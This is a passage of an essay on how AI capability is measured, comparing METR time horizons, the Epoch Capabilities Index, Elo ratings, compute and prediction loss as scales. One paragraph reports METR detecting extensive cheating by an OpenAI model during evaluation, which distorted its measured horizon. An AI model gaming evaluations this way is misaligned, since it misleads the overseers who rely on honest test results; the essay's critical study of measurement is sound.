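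A system that reaches a level only one person in 1,000 reaches doesn't necessarily resemble that person. Suppose a system is at level 2, which 1% of people reach, on both reasoning and knowledge. If the two abilities were unrelated in people, one person in 10,000 would reach that level on both, and if they always went together, one in 100 would. With 18 scales, there may be no person with the same profile as the system.

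Using the whole world population as the reference also makes "above average" easier to reach. Romero and colleagues note that their population includes babies and people with cognitive decline, so an AI system can score above the world average but below the average for healthy, educated adults.

Like IQ, the formula can't measure how far a system exceeds human ability. If nobody can answer a question, p is zero and the level is infinite, whether the question is slightly or vastly too hard for people.

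"Human" in these comparisons also means one person under exam conditions. Almost nobody can multiply two ten-digit numbers in their head within ten seconds, so the task is rated at a very high level, and a pocket calculator is far above human level at it. With a pencil and a few minutes, most people who learned long multiplication could also get the answer.

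## Minutes of human work as a unit, 2025–2026

Percentiles can't measure how far a system exceeds human ability, but the time people need for a task has no upper limit and is measured in familiar units. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has used this time to build the current measure of AI that most resembles horsepower. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The model usually works several times faster than a person, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that it works for two hours.

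### From timed people to a horizon

Kwa and colleagues used 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, picking the file most likely to contain a password, takes a person a few seconds. Writing a script that converts data from one format to another takes 56 minutes, and making a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster takes eight hours.

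"Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks" uses more than 800 timed attempts by people, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. For attempts of one hour and four hours, that is two hours, twice the first time and half the second. Twenty-one tasks had no human times, so their lengths are estimates. Each model tried each task about eight times, and a program marked every attempt as a success or a failure.

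The last step fits a curve to each model's results:

P(success) = σ(α(log h − log t)).

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's horizon, α is the slope of the curve, and σ is the logistic curve from Rasch's model. In terms of odds, the formula is

odds of success = (h / t)^α.

When a task is exactly as long as a model's horizon, the odds of success are 1:1, or 50%. On METR's original tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and reached 80% success at 25 minutes, according to a LessWrong post in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). These two figures imply a slope of about 0.8. With that slope, the formula gives GPT-5 a 23% chance of success on ten-hour tasks.

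That chance is an average over tasks. METR's web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The formula has the same form as Rasch's model with slopes, except that difficulty is measured in minutes of human work. This is an advance because it rules out the squaring that made ratios of ability arbitrary in Rasch's model. Squaring the lengths would turn a 10-minute task into a 100-minute one, and timing the task would show that to be wrong. So it is meaningful to say that one model completes tasks twice as long as another. Each model's horizon is also calculated from its own results, so new models don't change the scores of old ones.

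### The values and their limits

In January 2026 METR (2026) expanded the set to 228 tasks and recalculated the horizons. The table gives some of them in minutes, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| Model | Original tasks | Expanded tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
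| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

GPT-5's horizon is 26 times GPT-4's on the original tasks and 61 times on the expanded ones. Switching to the expanded tasks also shortened the doubling time for models released since 2024 from 109 days to 89. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at about 196 days, partly because METR kept the old values for the earliest models.

In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. The software had penalised steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too shallow. A strong model succeeds on most of the tasks in the set, so a shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length, which gives the model a longer horizon. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon fell to 293 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6's was 719 minutes.

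METR (2026) also tested how much Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon depends on the model's occasional failures on very easy tasks. Counting every task under 15 minutes as a success lowers the horizon to nine hours, because without those failures the fitted curve can be steeper and falls to 50% at a shorter task length.

Leaving out the tasks whose text is public reduces the horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes. The drop is mostly due to a handful of research tasks on which Opus 4.6 did very well. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on them.

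The task lengths are also uncertain. About 80% of single timings fall within a factor of three of a task's "true" length, and about 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. The longest listed times are therefore likely to be overestimates, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. A rough correction, applied only to the private tasks, gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes, less than half the published value. METR warns against putting much weight on the corrected figures, but they show how much the measured horizon can change while the model stays the same.

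Few tasks constrain the curve at the top of the range. Of the 228 tasks, 31 take eight hours or more, and METR had human timings for only five of these. None takes longer than 30 hours. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the expanded set as nearly saturated. In May, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its graph, it included a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

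METR (2026) reported in June that it had detected more cheating from GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, than from any other public model it had tested with the same software. The trade publication R&D World gives three estimates of the model's time horizon, which depend heavily on how the cheating attempts are scored. Counting them as failures, METR's usual rule, gave 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of the three a robust measurement.

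METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November 2026. It added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one new task, models had to design AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Longer tasks can extend the range of time horizons that can be measured, but people have to grade open-ended work like this, and it may not fall on the same curve as tasks that a program can check.

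### What a doubling of minutes doubles

Horizons that double every few months grow exponentially, but the time people need for a task may also grow exponentially with its difficulty. A chess player might see a checkmate in one move within a second, but need a minute for a checkmate in three and an hour for one in six, because every extra move multiplies the possibilities to consider.

Suppose each level of difficulty doubles the time a skilled person needs, so tasks at levels 1, 2, 3 and 4 take 2, 4, 8 and 16 minutes. A model that improves by one level every four months then has a horizon that doubles every four months. Its progress is linear in levels and exponential in minutes, and the same results support both descriptions. On this view, the model's gains are linear, and its horizon grows exponentially because the time people need doubles with each level.

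There is some evidence for such a pattern in people. When several people do the same METR task, their times differ by multiples more than by a fixed number of minutes, and psychologists commonly assume the same when they model response times. METR's results also look steady if we count the tasks a model completes. The tasks range from about one second to 30 hours, which is about 17 doublings. If they were spread evenly over that range, each doubling would contain about 6% of the tasks, so the horizon would double each time models completed another 6%. *How to game the METR plot*, a LessWrong post, makes a related complaint that the horizon may add little information to the percentage of tasks completed.

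The choice between the two descriptions greatly changes how large an improvement appears. From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, the horizon rose from 293 to 719 minutes, a gain of 426. If capability is proportional to minutes, this one step was larger than all the progress before it, including the invention of the computer and of language models. If capability is instead proportional to the logarithm of the minutes, the step was worth 1.3 doublings. GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of about two seconds, so the progress from GPT-2 to Opus 4.5 was worth about 13 doublings.

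The example depends partly on the uncertain value for Opus 4.6. With only the private tasks, its horizon is 431 minutes, so the increase is about 138 minutes if Opus 4.5 stays near 293. The general point still holds, because whenever a horizon more than doubles, the increase is larger than the entire previous horizon.

Replacing a 100-horsepower engine with a 250-horsepower one adds more power than the first engine had, which makes sense because power adds. Minutes of task length don't add under METR's definition. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a 1,000-hour task, because many people could share the work. In METR's sense, the parts of a long task depend on each other, as when debugging a system where each repair exposes a new fault. Nobody has shown that the second hour of such a task demands as much additional capability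 as the first.

### Paying by the hour

Minutes of work can be added up as wages. Employers pay for work by the hour, so a system that can do tasks twice as long might reasonably count as twice as useful, regardless of how its intelligence has changed. Kwa and colleagues used a rate of about $144 an hour for a software engineer at Google. Wages at that rate are proportional to minutes, so a 293-minute task costs about $700 and a 719-minute task about $1,720. Money also has a true zero and equal steps.

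But these sums are the value of one successful attempt. At a model's horizon half the attempts fail, and someone has to find out which ones.

 

Doubling the horizon does not double the degree of automation, according to one of the original paper's main authors, writing for METR (2026). Even if a model needs human help half as often, its failures will probably be more complicated and take longer to fix. Some work also isn't worth handing over unless the model succeeds at least 98% of the time. A worker whose day consists of five-minute tasks gains nothing when a model's horizon rises from five hours to twelve.

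OpenAI's SWE-Lancer benchmark offers a direct test because it consists of freelance programming jobs with the fees that clients paid. If pay rises with hours and hours rise with difficulty, models should fail more often on the expensive jobs. But OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success. The METR author writes that he still doesn't know why.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by Naam, compares METR's graph with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally, and finds much shorter horizons on real work. At 80% success, OpenAI's internal horizon also grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's graph predict. Wages may still be a sensible unit for usefulness, but the minutes would have to be measured on work that employers pay for.

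### Whose minutes

METR mostly times contractors with about five years' experience, who are new to the code they work on. To see how much this matters, Kwa and colleagues took several real problems from METR's own software and compared contractors with the maintainers, the staff who look after that code. Four of the problems had times for both:

| Problem | Maintainer (minutes) | Contractor (minutes) | Ratio |
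|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 81 | 16 |
| 8 | 20 | 113 | 5.7 |
| 9-2 | 5 | 69 | 14 |
| 11 | 5 | 93 | 19 |

The ratio of contractors' times to maintainers' times varies between problems, so the choice of whom to time changes how tasks compare with each other. If contractors always took ten times as long, the choice would only change the size of the unit, as choosing a weaker horse would have done for Watt. Instead, problem 8 took a maintainer four times as long as problem 1, but took a contractor only 1.4 times as long. These are single timings, and the contractor's solution to problem 8 still needed changes, so the exact ratios mean little.

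The models' results fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. A maintainer took five minutes to do Problem 11, which required writing simple comments in ten files, but none of three models managed it in about 30 attempts. METR therefore recommends thinking of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or a freelancer.

METR leaves out failed attempts when it calculates a task's length, partly because contractors often gave up for reasons that don't apply to models. Their pay encouraged them to abandon a hard task early and start another. Kwa and colleagues calculated the contractors' own horizon with the formula they use for models and got about 1.5 hours, although the contractors could spend up to eight hours on a task. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* uses these human failures to define a different horizon, the longest task at which a model is more reliable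 than the people. This horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's over the same period.

### Half the time or four times in five

The horizon also depends on the required success rate. In the 2025 paper, horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter than at 50%. For Opus 4.6, the horizon is about ten times shorter, roughly 70 minutes at 80% compared with 12 hours at 50%.

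The ratio between two models' horizons depends on the success rate, because METR fits a separate slope for each model. If every model had the same slope, raising the success rate would shrink all horizons by the same factor and leave the ratios unchanged. GPT-5's horizon was 1.5 times o3's at 50% success and 1.25 times at 80%. Opus 4.6's is 2.5 times Opus 4.5's at 50% and about 1.4 times at 80%. Neither success rate gives a more correct ratio than the other.

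Giving all models the same slope would remove this problem, much as equal slopes do in Rasch's model. METR tried this in March 2026, and the shared-slope curve predicted results on held-out tasks better than any other curve it compared. It gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of a little over eight hours. Choosing a better curve is not enough to measure horizons at very high success rates. The METR author estimates that a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks in every range of lengths, with almost no scoring errors.

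### The horizon and the four conditions

The first condition is that the definition not depend on a particular population. The time horizon fails it because a task's length is defined by how long people take to do it. METR could keep its present timings forever, but for each new task it would still need people comparable to those it timed before.

Minutes of human work come closer to meeting the second condition, a true zero, because no task takes less than zero minutes. However, some of the recorded time isn't spent on the task itself. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. If this takes five minutes of both a 10-minute task and a 60-minute task, the longer task involves 11 times as much work, not six. As with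 reaction times, zero minutes may not correspond to zero of the quantity we want to measure.

Minutes are equal as durations, but the third condition requires equal steps of capability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) tested the assumption that difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time, estimating the shape of the relationship from data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, and the relationship was close to linear elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. So neither equal numbers of minutes nor equal numbers of doublings have been shown to be equal steps of capability.

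On the fourth condition, agreement between instruments, Kwa and colleagues provide a good test. They calculated horizons from a second set of programming tasks, SWE-bench Verified, whose lengths are estimates for an engineer who already knows the code:

| Model | METR's tasks (minutes) | SWE-bench Verified (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 6.4 | 0.8 |
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 |
| o1 | 39 | 51 |

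The time horizon of o1 is 6 times that of Claude 3 Opus on METR's tasks and about 62 times on SWE-bench Verified. The horizon doubles every 143 days on METR's tasks, measured with 2024 models, and about every 70 days on SWE-bench Verified. Part of the reason for these differences is that the time estimates for SWE-bench Verified's easy tasks were too short, which exaggerates the difference in length between easy and hard tasks. Contractors needed 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes for four fixes estimated to take under 15 minutes, while the estimates for two harder fixes were about right. Correcting the estimates might bring the two sets of results closer together, but it would require many more than these six timings.

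The differences are larger still outside programming. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other kinds of task, including self-driving and operating a computer through its screen. Horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, but horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter. The gap may be real, because a model can be good at programming and bad at reading a screen. But it means that a model's horizon in minutes depends on the kind of work, unlike an engine's horsepower rating, which is the same for every job.

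## Capability indexes, ratings and measures of input, 2025–2026

A model's time horizon depends on the kind of work, so some researchers combine results from many different tests. Epoch AI, an institute that tracks AI progress, combines them into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method to compare models released years apart. A single benchmark rarely allows this comparison, because old models fail nearly every question on a new benchmark and new models correctly answer nearly every question on an old one.

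### Stitching benchmarks together

The ECI uses the formula

score = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)).

C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and σ is the logistic curve from Rasch's model. A model scores 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability. The slope α_b sets how quickly scores rise with capability around that point. The method is item response theory applied to whole benchmarks instead of single questions.

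Suppose models A and B score 27% and 50% on benchmark X, and models B and C score 27% and 50% on a harder benchmark, Y. If both benchmarks have a slope of 0.1, a score of 27% means a model is 10 points below the benchmark's difficulty. B is therefore 10 points above A, and C is 10 points above B. We can put A and C on the same scale, 20 points apart, although they never took the same test.

Nobody knows the slopes and difficulties beforehand, so a computer program looks for the values of all three quantities that best fit all the scores. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, fewer than one in five of the possible pairs of model and benchmark. The resulting ranking was roughly what users would expect, with GPT-5 above o3 and o3 above GPT-4o.

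The fit depends on how people group questions into benchmarks. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty would make its questions count for about twice as much.

### A scale with two fixed points

As in other item response models with slopes, we can add a constant to every capability and difficulty, or multiply them all and adjust the slopes, without changing any predicted score. Someone therefore has to choose both the zero and the unit. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, an old test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which put GPT-5 at 2.65. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 in the published index, according to its *Methodology*.

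GPT-5 has 1.15 times the score of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the published index. On the paper's scale, the ratio is 1.3 to 1.5, depending on the version of Sonnet. Neither ratio is meaningful. Epoch AI describes the scale as arbitrary and absolute values as "meaningless by themselves" in its *FAQ*.

But it also describes the scale as linear, so that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. This is a claim that the scale is an interval scale, and the formula gives that claim a definite meaning. If we treat a score of 75% as odds of 3 to 1, a gain of 10 points multiplies a model's odds on a given benchmark by the same factor anywhere on the scale. The factor is about 2.2 on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and about 8 on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles with a steeper slope.

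Equal steps on the ECI may not be equal steps in capability. Like early thermometer scales, the ECI has two fixed points. Mercury and alcohol thermometers that agreed at both points gave different readings between them, and the spacing of the ECI similarly depends on the curve it assumes.

### The same scores with different steps

Let models A, B and C have ECI scores of 130, 140 and 150. We can recode these as 1, 2 and 4, so that every 10 points doubles the number. Benchmark X, with a difficulty of 140, becomes 2, and Y, with a difficulty of 150, becomes 4. We then replace the formula with

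odds = (capability / difficulty)^1.44.

| Model | ECI | New number | Score on X, either formula | Score on Y, either formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 130 | 1 | 27% | 12% |
| B | 140 | 2 | 50% | 27% |
| C | 150 | 4 | 73% | 50% |

The two versions rank the models in the same order and predict the same scores. In the first, C's lead over B is the same size as B's lead over A, and in the second it is twice the size. We could not determine from any benchmark result which version is right, for the same reason that Lord could stretch the ability scale without changing anyone's answers.

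Ho and colleagues also tried replacing the logistic curve with a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%. The straight line explained 86.8% of the variation in scores and the logistic curve 86.4%, and the two performed about equally well on scores left out of the fit. Yet they space the models differently. On a single benchmark, the rises from 50% to 73% and from 73% to 88% count as equal steps on the logistic curve, but on the straight line the first is about 1.5 times as large as the second.

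Many users were less impressed by the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 than by the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Ho and colleagues estimate the later step at about 1.0 units and the earlier one at about 0.6. They suggest that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the change less noticeable, and warn that their data on early models are sparse. But the index can't show that the users were wrong, because renumbering the scale to compress its upper part could make the two steps equal.

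Another objection is that ECI graphs mostly show the order of the models. The models' scores correlate with their ranks at about 0.97, and rank is a poor measure of the speed of progress because a company could gain ten ranks by splitting one improvement into ten releases. This objection is weaker than it sounds, since any fairly even spread of scores correlates strongly with rank. But it does mean that a plausible-looking graph is little evidence that the spacing between scores is right.

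Epoch cautions that other things people care about need not scale linearly with the ECI. When the index came out, a 5-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon. At that rate, the 20-point gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 corresponds to four doublings, or a horizon about 16 times as long.

### Did progress speed up in 2024?

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, and that METR's time horizon shows a similar change later that year. Epoch AI links this to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. With data up to September 2026, it puts the rate at 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 for models without reasoning.

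The ratio of 14 to 6 depends on the curve, but not on the choice of 130 and 150. It may also depend on which benchmarks people were writing at the time. Designers aim for questions that separate current models, since they learn little from a benchmark on which every model scores 0% or 100%. Around 2024 they produced many new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, the tasks reasoning models do best. Adding such tests shifts the index's definition of "capability" towards those models' strengths.

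The fit should correct for part of this, because the formula allows each benchmark its own slope. Benchmarks from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones. The formula can separate a steeper benchmark from faster progress only by assuming that every benchmark follows the same curve, shifted or stretched. Real benchmarks follow that curve more or less closely. METR's graph isn't an independent check, because it may have the same problem. Its shortest tasks come from one set and most of the longer ones from another.

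Epoch found no acceleration when it used WeirdML alone. Ho and colleagues had built a detector for such changes, which measured progress becoming 1.95 times as fast in April 2024, just short of their threshold of 2. On simulated data with no acceleration, the detector raised a false alarm 38% of the time. A real acceleration remains quite possible, since reasoning models were a large change in method, but the index is weak evidence for its size.

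### People on the same scale

*A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, added groups of people to the fit, from average adults to committees of experts. According to the paper, most people score almost perfectly on ARC-AGI and near chance on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, while many models do the reverse. A single number for each test-taker cannot reproduce both orders of difficulty, and the version with one scale worked only after the researchers left out eight benchmarks that people find easy.

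The model predicted left-out scores much better with four separate abilities. The best AI systems were above every human group on scientific knowledge and reasoning, but below the experts on abstract puzzles. These positions are uncertain because only 6% of the possible scores existed. Repeated runs produced the same four abilities only when the researchers assumed that experts are at least as good as average adults at everything and that new releases tend to improve on old ones. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently.

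No ECI value therefore means "human level". AI models differ from one another in the same way, but less. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models do better on a coding benchmark than their capability score predicts, and worse on one that involves working out where a photograph was taken. Epoch AI now publishes separate indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, and concedes that developers can inflate a model's score by optimising for particular benchmarks.

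### Elo ratings and the odds of winning

AI models can also be rated through contests. Chess players have used ratings designed by the physicist Arpad Elo since the 1960s, and the website LMArena rates models in much the same way. Its visitors ask a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one.

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the underlying model in 1952. Each player has a strength, and

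odds that A beats B = strength of A / strength of B.

A player of strength 4 playing one of strength 2 wins twice as often as they lose. Elo's formula puts these strengths on a logarithmic scale, so a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, and a lead of about 120 points means odds of 2 to 1. A chess player with twice another's rating is therefore not twice as good. Leaving draws aside, the formula gives a player rated 2,800 odds of over 3,000 to 1 of beating one rated 1,400.

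Elo points form an interval scale, but Bradley-Terry strengths have a true zero, at which a player always loses. Doubling a player's strength doubles their odds of beating any given opponent. The model predicts that if A has 2 to 1 odds of beating B, and B has the same odds of beating C, then A has 4 to 1 odds of beating C. If A and C turn out to be evenly matched, no set of strengths can describe all three results.

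So this is a ratio scale, but it measures winning. If the same two players, with strengths 4 and 2, play three-game matches, the stronger one wins 74% of the matches, which is odds of 2.9 to 1. The ratio of their strengths has risen from 2 to 2.9, though neither is playing any better. Games with more luck in them lower the ratio.

The assumed curve matters here too, though less. If the odds are 2 to 1 for A against B and 2 to 1 for B against C, A's chance of beating C is 80% with the logistic curve and 80.5% with a normal curve. Detecting that difference would take tens of thousands of games.

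Even if being good at chess simply means winning, the strength of the best programs is hard to measure. They no longer lose to people, so their strength relative to a human champion is effectively infinite, and no number of further games against the champion would show whether a new program is further ahead than the last one. Against each other the programs mostly draw, so organisers of computer tournaments start games from positions that favour one side. The measured gap between two programs then depends on which positions the organisers choose.

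Suppose voters prefer one model's answers to another's three times out of four. Those 3-to-1 odds are useful to a company choosing a chatbot, but most work isn't a contest, and the votes don't show whether the first model can solve any problem that the second can't. It may have won by explaining the same facts more clearly.

### Computing, energy and price

Some quantities connected with AI have always had proper units. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to produce a model, so a model trained with 10²⁵ operations used ten times as much compute as one trained with 10²⁴. Electricity use is measured in joules and cost in dollars.

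Measures of input, such as training compute, record what goes into a system, as coal consumption does for a steam engine. An engine that burns twice the coal delivers twice the power only if it is equally efficient, and Boulton and Watt could charge for saved coal only because engines differ in efficiency. Ho and colleagues give a similar example in AI. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with around a fifth of the training compute, yet a measure based on compute alone would rate Grok 4 about five times as capable.

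Training compute can stand in for capability among models trained by the same method at different sizes, where more compute generally means higher scores. It can't stand in for capability when models were trained by different methods or in different years. Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of about 6 each year, though their estimates range from 1 to 50.

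Reasoning models also use computing each time they answer. *Position* suggests modelling this the way psychologists model response times, with one number for how much effort a question requires and another for the model's tendency to think at length. The second number measures how much computing a model uses, so it can be high because the model deals thoroughly with hard problems or because it wastes effort on easy ones.

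Energy use is a less direct measure of capability than compute, because it also depends on the hardware. A 700-watt chip draws about the same power whether the answers are right or wrong, and a more efficient chip can run the same model on half the electricity. Energy becomes informative when we divide it by results. If two systems complete the same 100 tasks, one using 1 kilowatt-hour and the other 2, the first is twice as efficient at those tasks. We can't make this comparison for a task that only one of them can do.

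Price is the easiest measure to misread, because a company can halve what it charges for a model without changing what the model can do. The amount buyers will pay for a better model shows what the improvement is worth to them, but prices also reflect competition and how much money investors are willing to lose.

The cost of a finished task is more useful. Suppose an AI system's attempt costs $2, checking it costs $3, and half the attempts succeed. Each success then costs $10. A programmer who earns $144 an hour and needs 15 minutes for the same task costs $36, or 3.6 times as much. This ratio is meaningful, but only for that task at that week's prices.

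### Bits of prediction

Prediction loss is a more direct measure of what a model does. Developers train language models to predict the next token of a text, and the loss is the average number of bits needed to encode each token using the model's predictions. If the model gives each token that actually comes next a probability of 1/4, the loss is 2 bits per token, and if the probability is 1/2, the loss is 1 bit. Different models divide text into tokens of different lengths, so a fair comparison uses bits per character.

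Zero on this scale means perfect prediction, but on a measure of capability it should mean no capability. No model can reach zero on ordinary text, because nobody can know exactly what a writer will put next. We could instead count the bits a model saves compared with random guessing, but the total would then depend on how we define a random guess.

Loss does give an exact law for one narrow task, reproducing a text exactly. The chance of success is 2 to the power of minus the text's total surprise in bits. A 20-token text with a loss of 0.2 bits per token has a total surprise of 4 bits, so the chance is 1 in 16. Reducing the loss to 0.1 bits per token raises the chance to 1 in 4. On a 200-token text, the same reduction multiplies the chance by about a million. Even for this task, then, the effect of a given improvement in loss depends on the length of the text.

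Most tasks have many acceptable answers and no such formula. Training a model to hold conversations or solve problems can make it more useful but worse at predicting ordinary text. Loss is a good measure of progress within one training method, where it falls smoothly as compute increases, but a poor one for comparing finished products.

### Attempts at a law

Thomson made temperature a ratio scale by connecting it to quantities that people could already measure. The nearest equivalent in Ho and colleagues' paper is the relation

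C = k log F + b,

where F is training compute and C is capability on their scale. The number k is the gain from additional compute, and b rises as training methods improve. They estimated k from three families of Meta's LLaMA models, each trained by a single method.

One can turn this relation round and express a model's capability as the compute that a fixed reference method would need to match it. Researchers call this effective compute. It has a unit and a zero, and it is rather like rating an engine by the coal that a standard engine would burn to do the same work. GPT-5 is 1.05 units above GPT-4 on the paper's scale, so its effective compute would be larger by these factors:

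| Reference family | k | GPT-5's effective compute as a multiple of GPT-4's |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 340 |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 190 |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 6,300 |

If k were the same for every family, changing the reference would not affect the ratios. As it is, they differ by a factor of more than 30. Ho and colleagues distrust the LLaMA 3.1 value, but the other two still differ by nearly a factor of 2. None of the families includes a model as capable as GPT-5, so all three figures are extrapolations.

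Large enough reference models would, in principle, remove the need to assume a curve, because effective compute requires only that two models score equally well. But a reference model that matches GPT-5 at coding might not match it at reading images, so the two tasks could give different estimates of GPT-5's effective compute. It is also unclear what twice the effective compute means. Coal burned by a standard engine is proportional to power only if the engine is equally efficient at every size, and engineers can check that by weighing what it lifts. AI researchers cannot make the same check because they have no independent measure of capability.

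Hernández-Orallo claims a more direct connection to compute for his scale in bits, on which each additional bit stands for a doubling of the compute needed to find a solution by search. He presents this as a well-founded way to quantify the pace of AI progress, and reports that his estimates of models' abilities correlate with the ECI at 0.76. If both scales followed the logarithm of the same compute, they would be linearly related, but a correlation of that size doesn't establish this. The two also involve different compute, since his theory refers to what a universal search through programs would need, and Ho and colleagues' relation refers to what developers used for training.
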